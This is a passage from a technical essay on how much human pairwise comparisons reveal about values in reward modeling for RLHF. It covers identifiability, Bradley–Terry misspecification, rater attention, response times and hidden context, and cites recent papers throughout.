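If $\delta$ can be anything, every reward function $r$ fits every set of choices. The Bradley–Terry formula sets $\delta$ to zero, so what it identifies about a rater's values depends on that assumption as well as on the data. How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that inferring a reward to imitate a person doesn't fundamentally require knowing the person's true preferences, but inferring one to understand the person does.

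### Shifts, scales and shaping

As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons identify only differences in reward, even under the Bradley–Terry assumption. All of a prompt's scores can therefore shift by the same amount without changing the fit to the data. This is harmless when training a policy on the usual objective, since the policy has to answer whichever prompt it gets.

The same freedom can appear within a prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the fitted scores for a fixed set of answers are unique up to one constant if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any answer to any other. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never across the pairs, we can't tell from their choices whether A is better than C. Most answers in RLHF datasets appear under only one prompt, so the links have to come from features that the network finds in many different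 answers. The network's scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect those features.

Comparison data also can't identify the scale of the rewards. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the rater's sensitivity, the number that multiplies every reward difference in the choice formula, is 0.5. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a sensitivity of 1 give exactly the same choice probabilities. In both cases, the rater picks each answer over the next one down 62% of the time and the best over the worst 73% of the time. Engineers set the sensitivity to 1 by convention. Fixing it this way does little harm for a single rater, because the order of the answers stays the same, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty strength $\tau$, which engineers tune anyway.

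The scale matters more when someone wants to compare how strongly different people feel. A rater who picks A 73% of the time may have a strong preference but choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. Richer models have the same problem. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation, which is meant to capture disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes no prediction. For example, means one point apart with standard deviations of 0.71 predict an 84% preference, and so do means two points apart with standard deviations of 1.41. A large fitted standard deviation is therefore not, on its own, evidence of much disagreement.

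Tasks with several steps add an ambiguity called potential shaping. Let $R(s,u,s')$ be the reward for taking action $u$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,u,s') = R(s,u,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last. Suppose a robot carries a cup from a shelf, through a hall, to a table, with no discounting. It earns 0 for entering the hall and 1 for reaching the table. If $\Phi$ is 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, the shaped reward gives it 1 for entering the hall and 0 for reaching the table. Every complete trip still earns 1 in total, so raters who compare complete trips would choose the same way under either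 reward.

Both rewards also favour the same policies as long as every trip ends at the table. But a developer who inspected the shaped reward might conclude that the raters wanted the cup in the hall, and a robot maximising that reward would leave it there if it could stop early. Comparisons that included unfinished trips would distinguish the two rewards. Similarly, comparisons of a language model's finished answers don't determine how to divide an answer's score among its steps, which makes it hard to use them to find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

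### Values and the rule for choosing

None of these changes can make a complete answer look better than a rival that the rater values more. That protection depends on knowing the human choice model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where that model is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

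"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Other pairs of planner and reward function fit as well. If a rater usually picks A over B, the rater may value A more and tend to choose what they value more, value B more and tend to choose what they value less, or value neither and choose by habit.

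Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out the last two. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The habit explanation comes close to that minimum, since it is the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward. A realistic explanation is longer, because it also has to separate the person's values from their biases. The reversed explanation is about as long as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner.

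This part of the argument is less secure than the first theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could make the realistic explanation the shortest. They claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

If the ambiguity is total, any policy could turn out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some compatible reward function. Regret is the value lost by not following the best policy.

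Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are claims about people's values or biases that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that raters usually choose the better answer when the difference is obvious. Few people would dispute that, and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out inferring values, but it does mean that developers who infer them from comparisons are relying on a judgment about human rationality, even if all they did was choose a loss function. Economists also rely on one when they assume that people maximize expected reward.

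### Differences that raters don't notice

It is hard to take seriously a rater who systematically picks whatever they value least. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a similar ambiguity arises with raters who simply have limited attention. The model is

$$\ell = d + \beta\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in value a rater would find between two answers after considering everything relevant, so it corresponds to the intended value. Attention, $\beta$, is zero or positive and determines how much that difference affects the rater's choice. The default, $d$, is any pull towards one answer that doesn't depend on $\Delta$, such as its position or format. Both $\beta$ and $d$ can vary from pair to pair. Xing motivates the formula with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine something only as far as the effort seems worthwhile, but assumes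 the formula rather than deriving it in general.

Suppose raters choose A over B 57% of the time, which is log odds of 0.3. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | $d$ | $\beta$ | $\Delta$ | Chance of choosing A now | Chance if attention rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters see it | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% | 57% |
| A is much better but raters mostly miss it | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 57% | 95% |
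| B is better but A looks more appealing | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 | 57% | 45% |

Xing proves the general case by choosing any values for the answers and any levels of attention, then setting each pair's default to $d = \ell - \beta\Delta$, which makes every choice probability fit exactly. This is the same subtraction O'Hagan uses, with the default in place of the discrepancy. If we assume there are no defaults, a clear majority shows which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much, because a difference of any size fits with a suitable level of attention. A larger network doesn't help, since all these explanations predict the same labels. With a Bayesian prior, the choice between them would only reflect what the analyst already believed.

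The Fisher information matrix gives another way to see this. It measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the unknowns. If $q$ is the chance of choosing A and the default is known, the matrix for one label, with $\Delta$ first and $\beta$ second, is

$$I = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix} \beta^2 & \beta\Delta \\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is the first multiplied by $\Delta/\beta$, so the matrix has rank one, and the label is informative only about the product of the two unknowns. For example, the choice probabilities are the same when $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 2 as when $\beta$ is 0.25 and $\Delta$ is 4. A thousand labels on the same pair multiply the matrix by a thousand, but its rank is still one. The rank also remains one if the default is unknown as well.

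The problem is mild if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because the Bradley–Terry score is then the true value multiplied by $\beta$, and only the scale is unknown. It is more serious when attention varies or when defaults depend on the answers themselves. If each answer has some superficial appeal $b$, such as a confident tone, and the default is the difference in appeal, the fitted score is exactly $\beta$ times the value, plus $b$. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, so no test of fit would detect the problem, and showing each pair in both orders wouldn't remove it. Uneven attention can also make the model misspecified, so much that it reverses the ranking of three answers even though the majority picks the better answer in every pair. Xing finds cycles that no single score can explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models.

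An even split is particularly hard to interpret. It may mean that two answers are equally good, or that raters missed a difference, however large. If one of two summaries of a medical paper gets the dose wrong and no rater checks it, the choices split evenly and a reward model gives both summaries the same score. Xing points out that such labels are as random as possible but carry no information about the difference in value.

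When attention is low but not zero, we need many more labels. Suppose we want to tell which of two answers is better with at most a 10% chance of error, and we already know $\beta$ and that there is no default. By Xing's lower bound, any method needs at least 3 labels if $\beta$ times the size of the difference is 1, and at least 257 if it is 0.1.

An even split can also reflect different kinds of disagreement among raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't separate three situations: every rater is equally likely to pick either answer, half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody has a preference and the interface makes them guess. It also shows that asking the same rater twice distinguishes a divided group from an undecided one, and that letting raters decline to choose reveals how many have no preference.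 Asking twice works because only an undecided rater contradicts their own earlier answer, whereas two different raters disagree half the time in both groups. Neither method would expose the wrong dose, though, because raters who missed it would guess again or report that the summaries seemed equally good.

### What remains open for an emulator

Most of this ambiguity disappears if a reward model only has to predict choices. All three explanations of the 57% preference predict 57%, so someone building an emulator doesn't need to choose among them. The same is true of shifted scores, rescaled rewards, and a planner with its sign reversed. Rawat and Rust note that economists' "reduced-form" models also don't require the assumption that people are rational.

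Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the emulator's target as the probability that one answer is preferred to another for a given prompt. They treat this probability as the basic information in comparison data, whether or not any scores produced it. If some Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities, minimizing the training loss with unlimited data recovers them for essentially every pair that the dataset compares.

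Comparison data don't determine what raters would choose between answers that nobody compared. Suppose raters have judged only English answers. Two networks could agree on every English pair but rank French answers in opposite orders, and the labels would fit both equally well. O'Hagan places the same limit on calibration at the edge of the observed range. This becomes a practical problem when training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the raters saw.

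Pukdee and colleagues measure the danger with what they call connectivity. For any two scoring functions the network could represent, they divide how much the functions differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of functions. If it is zero, functions that make the same predictions in training can give different scores in the test. To see whether connectivity matters on real data, they froze a language model, trained a separate linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose instructions.

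| Training data | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin between scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, both of which emphasize safety, had the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But connectivity alone doesn't explain the results. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. This is plausible, but two factors can explain almost any pattern among four datasets. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

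Coverage also includes the conditions under which raters work. If raters paid full attention and nothing else changed, the explanations in the table predict 57%, 95% or 45% (last column). Labels from hurried raters can't be used to tell which prediction is right, whether we fit an emulator to them or estimate a parameter from them. The advantage of the parameter reading is that it makes the question explicit, and so indicates which new data would answer it. Under the emulator reading, raters with more time are a new simulator to run.

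### How long raters take

The time a rater takes can separate quantities that the choice alone combines. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the preferred answer at a rate $v$, which represents the difference in value. The distance to each boundary, $b$, represents the rater's caution. The log odds of choosing A are $2bv$, so choices reveal only the product, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a version of this model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. The average time to decide is

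$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

which depends on the ratio of $b$ to $v$ as well as their product. Suppose one rater has $b = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, and another has $b = 2$ and $v = 0.25$. Both choose A 73% of the time, but the second takes 16 times as long on average.

Xing looked for this kind of information in an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was on every trial. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

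Part of this contrast comes from the design. Because the trials were symmetric, one choice could reveal almost nothing about the size of a gap, and repeated choices would reveal the product of attention and gap size. Even at 0.035 bits per trial, it would take at least 29 trials to gather one bit. The task also had a visible right answer, whereas comparing two essays involves reading time, interruptions and differences in length.

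A more basic problem limits what response times can reveal about values. They measure how quickly evidence built up in the rater's mind. If nobody looks at the dose in the medical summaries, no evidence about it builds up, and the times would look like those for two equally good summaries. Response times can distinguish haste from a close call, but they can't show whether a careful rater missed an important difference.

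When raters differ, response times could also help recover the average of their values. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), this average can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 70% of raters value A one point above B, and the other 30% value B four points above A. A wins 52% of the choices, the same share as if every rater valued A 0.07 points more than B. Yet on average, the raters value B half a point more than A.

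Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that under the drift-diffusion model, choices and response times together identify the average difference in value across raters, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Their method first estimates the model's decision boundary, mainly from how rare very fast responses are. It then gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, so that the weighted choices average to the mean difference in value. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between payments at different times, the method did about as well as a version that was given the boundary. A method that used only choices had a bias that more data didn't remove.

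The proof assumes, perhaps optimistically, that all raters share the same boundary, which also puts their values on a common scale. In the experiment with the bars, the effect of a given gap on the log odds varied sixfold between participants, although differences in eyesight or effort could explain some of this. Echenique and colleagues add that standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times, though recording them would take little extra work.

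The parameter reading needs this information to separate values from caution, but an emulator of choices doesn't. Even so, *ResponseRank* suggests that extra signals of how strongly someone prefers an answer may help an emulator when there are few comparisons.

### Anchors and rankings

Fang and colleagues fix the scale of a reward by judging answers one at a time. Each answer gets two labels, which record whether it passes a low threshold $t_1$ and a higher threshold $t_2$, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose an answer's reward varies around a mean $r$ with standard deviation $s$, following a bell curve. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the standard normal scores that correspond to its chances of passing, then

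$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\,z_1$$

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Another answer that passes them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but a standard deviation of 2. The thresholds set the zero and unit of the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. Because the same thresholds apply to every prompt, each prompt's scores can't be shifted separately.

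The result depends on "acceptable" and "good" meaning the same thing for every answer. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, with thresholds at chosen percentiles of their scores. Reward models trained this way did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which people disagree, so the extra labels are useful. But the scale they fix is largely that of the model that supplied them, and if that model fails to penalize the wrong dose, the anchors will contain the same error. The parameter reading needs anchors to give its scores a zero and a unit, while an emulator needs them only if it must also predict whether raters would call a single answer good, which pairwise comparisons don't record.

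Rankings of three or more answers help identify what different groups of raters want. Raheja and Pochhi report Qin and colleagues' result that pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Chidambaram and colleagues.

For example, suppose half the raters in one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second group all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both groups. Full rankings would distinguish the groups, because B is never the top choice in the first but is the top choice a third of the time in the second. Several pairwise choices linked to each rater could also distinguish them, because everyone in the first group who prefers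 A to B also prefers B to C.

The parameter reading needs such data whenever the raters differ and the developers want to know what each type of rater values. An emulator of anonymous pairwise choices does not need them, since it should predict 50% for every pair in either group. An emulator would need them to predict which of three answers a rater would rank first, or what a particular rater will choose next.

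## What misspecification means under each reading

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. O'Hagan's machine is a simple example, because the simulator is a straight line but friction makes the machine's real output a curve. O'Hagan fitted the line to noisy observations over three ranges of effort. The true efficiency is 0.65, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

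| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

With efforts between 2 and 6, the true value lies 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and 17 after 91. More data makes someone who assumes the straight-line model is correct more confident in a wrong estimate.

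Misspecification does less harm to someone who only wants to predict the machine's output. A slope of 0.529 understates the efficiency by 19%, but the line's predictions stay within 11% of the real output for efforts from 2 to 6. The predictions are unreliable far outside that range. At an effort of 20, the line overestimates the output by 63%.

Improving the prediction can even make the parameter estimate worse. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up, reaches a peak and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has a parameter for the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, but it gets the shape of the cooling wrong. When it is fitted to 91 observations from the first unit of time, it gives a heating rate of 10.6 and predicts a peak of 19.4 degrees, when the real peak is 12.2. When it is fitted to observations up to time 4, which include the peak, it predicts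 11.9 degrees, but the heating rate rises to 12.8. The prediction improves because the heating rate compensates for the simulator's error, making the curve start too steeply so that it can follow the cooling.

### What a discrepancy term repairs

The usual remedy is to add a flexible discrepancy term, $\delta(x)$, so that predictions can depart from the model's assumed form. O'Hagan added a Gaussian process centred on zero to the model of the machine and fitted it to efforts up to 4. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 became accurate and improved with more data. The estimate of $\theta$ became much less certain, which is better than false confidence, but it still missed the true value of 0.65, and more data didn't help. Predictions at an effort of 6 were tolerable but got worse at higher efforts, where the data contain no information about the discrepancy and the predictions return to the straight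 line.

Friction causes no loss at zero effort, and the loss grows as effort increases, so we know more about $\delta$ than that it averages zero. O'Hagan built this knowledge in by requiring $\delta$ to be zero and flat at the origin and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. In their study of the machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this sort. Extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where there are no measurements.

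For raters, the counterpart would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, such as that a confident tone can raise an answer's chances of being chosen but never lower them.

### Three answers in the wrong order

Xing constructs a case in which a Bradley–Terry model goes wrong in much the same way as the straight line. Three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters have no bias towards any of them, but they easily see the gap between B and C and need effort to see the gaps that involve A. At one setting of the example, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C.

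No scores can reproduce these numbers, because if A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, then A should lead C by 2.4, not 0.4. Training therefore produces a compromise. When the three pairs come up equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the error, $e$, is the same size on every pair. The predicted chances are then $0.599 - e$ for A over B, $0.599 + e$ for A over C and $0.881 - e$ for B over C. Their log odds fit a single set of scores only when $e$ is 0.129, and the scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

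| Pair | Raters choose the first | Bradley–Terry predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most raters pick the better answer, yet B gets the highest score. B's easy wins over C count as evidence of high value, and A's score doesn't reflect the advantages that raters mostly overlook.

If the scores are estimates of value, the model has the ranking wrong, and no number of further comparisons will correct it. If the network is an emulator, it is off by about 13 percentage points on each pair, a loss of 0.06 bits per comparison. That makes it a mediocre emulator, but it is easy to fix, because a network that reads both answers and predicts the choice directly can match all three percentages. Matching them still doesn't reveal the values, because the true gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, while the log odds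 differ by a factor of five.

Pukdee and colleagues describe what training converges to when no scores fit the raters' choices. They prove that the expected loss is a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. The scores therefore depend on how often raters compared each pair. If they compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would score about 0.1 higher than B, even if their preferences stayed the same. This weighting is sensible for an emulator, since it favors accuracy on the pairs that are compared most often. It is a problem if the scores are meant to estimate value, which shouldn't depend on how often each pair was compared.

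A perfect fit wouldn't prove the parameter reading right either. Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer always draws the winner from a strong language model and the loser from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model is then correctly specified, even though nobody has judged how good any answer is. The correct score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's, so an answer that the strong model writes three times as often scores 1.1.

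### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the same kind of misfit in real votes from Chatbot Arena. If scores exist, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero, but in the three-answer example they add up to 2.0. The test used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models, each pair with at least 100 votes after Xing dropped the ties. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds between pairs was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it.

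Some of that must be due to chance, because random voting errors also create loops that don't add up. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. A share as high as 4.2% had a probability of 0.008. At the usual significance levels, this result rejects any assignment of a single score to each model, not just the fitted scores.

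The misfit is also tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. On an evenly split pair, 0.0034 bits corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points. The loss in the three-answer example is nearly 18 times as large. The Bradley–Terry model is false as a claim that each model has one quality which explains the votes, but it emulates win rates almost perfectly. Few engineers would choose a more complicated emulator on this evidence.

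The result is hard to carry over to reward models for two reasons. The test compares whole language models, so each win rate averages over many prompts and voters. Averaging can create cycles even when voters are attentive, and it may also hide larger cycles among individual answers, which are what a reward model scores. The rejection is also somewhat fragile, because the probability rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

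### When the choice model is nearly right

Nobody expects a one-line formula to describe human choice exactly, so the important question for the parameter reading is whether a nearly correct choice model leads to a nearly correct reward. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are a person's actions rather than comparisons, and researchers there have reached rather different conclusions.

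In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan inferred rewards from simulated people with various biases, sometimes using the correct model of the bias and sometimes a standard model of noisy rationality. Using the wrong model hurt the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. Under the standard model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

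In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

Their illustration has a single recorded action on a scale from 0 to 1, say 0.9, and a reward parameter that is high for people who like high actions. The standard model infers a high parameter. Suppose that people with a parameter below 0.001 behave just as the model predicts, except that they are a billion times more likely to choose an action within an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. This quirk affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, yet it makes a very low parameter by far the best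 explanation of the recorded action.

Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, and it's hard to disagree, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the data are. Their encouraging theorem rules them out by assuming that the log probability of each action curves downwards, by at least some amount $c$, as the reward parameters vary. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

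where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's actual behaviour and the assumed model of it. Halving the divergence between model and person halves the bound on the squared error.

The constant matters, though, because the curvature for a Bradley–Terry comparison is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice, and this is close to zero for lopsided pairs. A network that predicts 99% when raters choose an answer 99.9% of the time is off by only 0.9 percentage points as an emulator, but its estimate of the difference in value is off by 2.3 in log-odds.

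In tests, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model of the person got closer to the person's behaviour. One test used ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. However, the behaviour being modelled came from a network that imitated all ten players, and the only unknown in the reward was one number, the position of the landing pad. A reward function that scores every possible answer leaves much more room for error.

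In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors common models of human choice can tolerate when the data are unlimited. One of these models is Boltzmann rationality, which is related to the Bradley–Terry formula but applies to tasks with many steps. It assumes that how often people take an action grows exponentially with the value it leads to. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, this model works for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how sensitive the person is to value. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

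The three-answer example involves an error of the harmful kind, because the raters' sensitivity differs from pair to pair. That error can at least show up in the data, because comparisons sometimes contradict one another. By contrast, Skalse and Abate point out that if a person takes every action with nonzero probability, some reward function always explains those probabilities exactly, so a wrong choice model may fit the actions perfectly.

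Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance between rewards, which runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. Skalse and Abate proved that under any choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two rewards can be close to 1 apart even when the behaviours they produce differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, a very weak reward and its exact opposite both leave a person almost indifferent, so both produce nearly random behaviour, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

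Another of their theorems shows that any error in the discount on later rewards, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. This happens because of potential shaping. An analyst who assumes a discount of 0.98 can't distinguish rewards that differ by $0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. If the real discount is 0.99, these rewards aren't equivalent, and each step leaves an error of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If the potential in some room is 1,000, the inferred reward contains a spurious penalty of 10 for entering it.

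This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose bound shrinks as the error in the discount shrinks, but the results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes shaping from the start. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true. They also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters, since doubling a reward can produce a large distance without changing any ranking. But their own result relies on enormous potentials. If an analyst could rule out any potential above 10, the spurious penalty would be at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

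Researchers have also tried to improve the choice models. Skalse describes work that builds in known human tendencies, such as risk aversion or a strong preference for the immediate future. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from data instead, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

A reward model that scores finished answers has no discount rate to get wrong, so only some of this applies to it. The theorem about small changes in behaviour still applies. If raters chose answer A over answer B 50.1% of the time and a slight bias lowered that to 49.9%, the inferred ranking would flip. This matters when raters split evenly because they missed an important error, such as a wrong dose.

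An emulator is nearly correct if its probabilities are nearly right on the pairs it has to judge, so misspecification doesn't pose the same problem for it as for an inferred parameter.

### What the network never sees

An emulator can still be misspecified, probably most often because an input is missing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the network. It might be who the rater is, the date, or which of two goals the instructions mentioned. They even include momentary lapses.

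Their main theorem is the Borda count result that Freedman cites. It holds regardless of where the choice probabilities come from, so it also explains the three-answer reversal, in which B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and always choose other content, while the other 20% always choose the grant information. The reward model then scores the grant information 1.39 below the alternative, however much the poorer users need it.

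An emulator of the whole group is right to predict 80%, but it is wrong about each individual user, since each user's choice in the example is certain. Its average loss can't go below 0.50, however large the network. With family income as an input, the loss could fall to zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need the missing input. They train a network to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of one score, so that a wide distribution indicates that something unrecorded affects the choices. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless, and withheld from the network which goal applied. The method detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalising answers with wide distributions also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around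 a chatbot's safety training. It is unclear how literally to take the widths, because Fang and colleagues later proved that pairwise choices do not determine the scale of such distributions.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can make the scores respect majority choices. In the three-answer example, doubling the weight on the pair A and B is enough. The paper also cites a result that as the pool of raters grows, their preferences will almost certainly contain a majority cycle. Together with the Arena votes, this suggests that cycles are easy to find and may often be too weak to matter for prediction.

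### Too small a network, and raters who change

A second cause is a network that can't represent the raters' choice probabilities. Dong and colleagues divide the resulting loss into two parts. One comes from answers the network can't tell apart. The other comes from cycles that remain in the choices even after the network has distinguished the answers, and that no score can express.

In the cycle of three answers, each beats the next 67% of the time. If a network can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the cycle disappears and the best it can predict is an even split, because one of them beats the second answer 67% of the time and the other only 33%. It loses 0.057 per comparison because it has merged two different answers. A richer network that distinguishes all three loses the same 0.057, but because its scores can't represent the cycle. A bigger network can therefore fix the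 merging, but only a model without scores can fit the cycle.

Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations therefore involve a trade-off, and in experiments on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a richer network could always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as the smaller one, so with unlimited data and perfect training, its best possible loss can't be higher. If the total loss rises, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or restricted, not the extra detail itself.

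Raters can also change after the network has learned to predict them. Suppose a vendor's first guidelines ask for thorough answers, and raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time. After complaints about padding, the vendor rewrites the guidelines and the figure drops to 40%. A network trained on equal numbers of comparisons from before and after the change predicts 55%, which is wrong for both sets of guidelines. Recording which guidelines applied to each comparison would fix this, but it would not help with future guidelines.

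Under the parameter reading, it isn't clear that the old scores have become wrong. If the raters' values changed, the estimate is out of date. If only their instructions changed, their values may not have changed, and perhaps neither set of choices reveals them.

### Internal and external discrepancy

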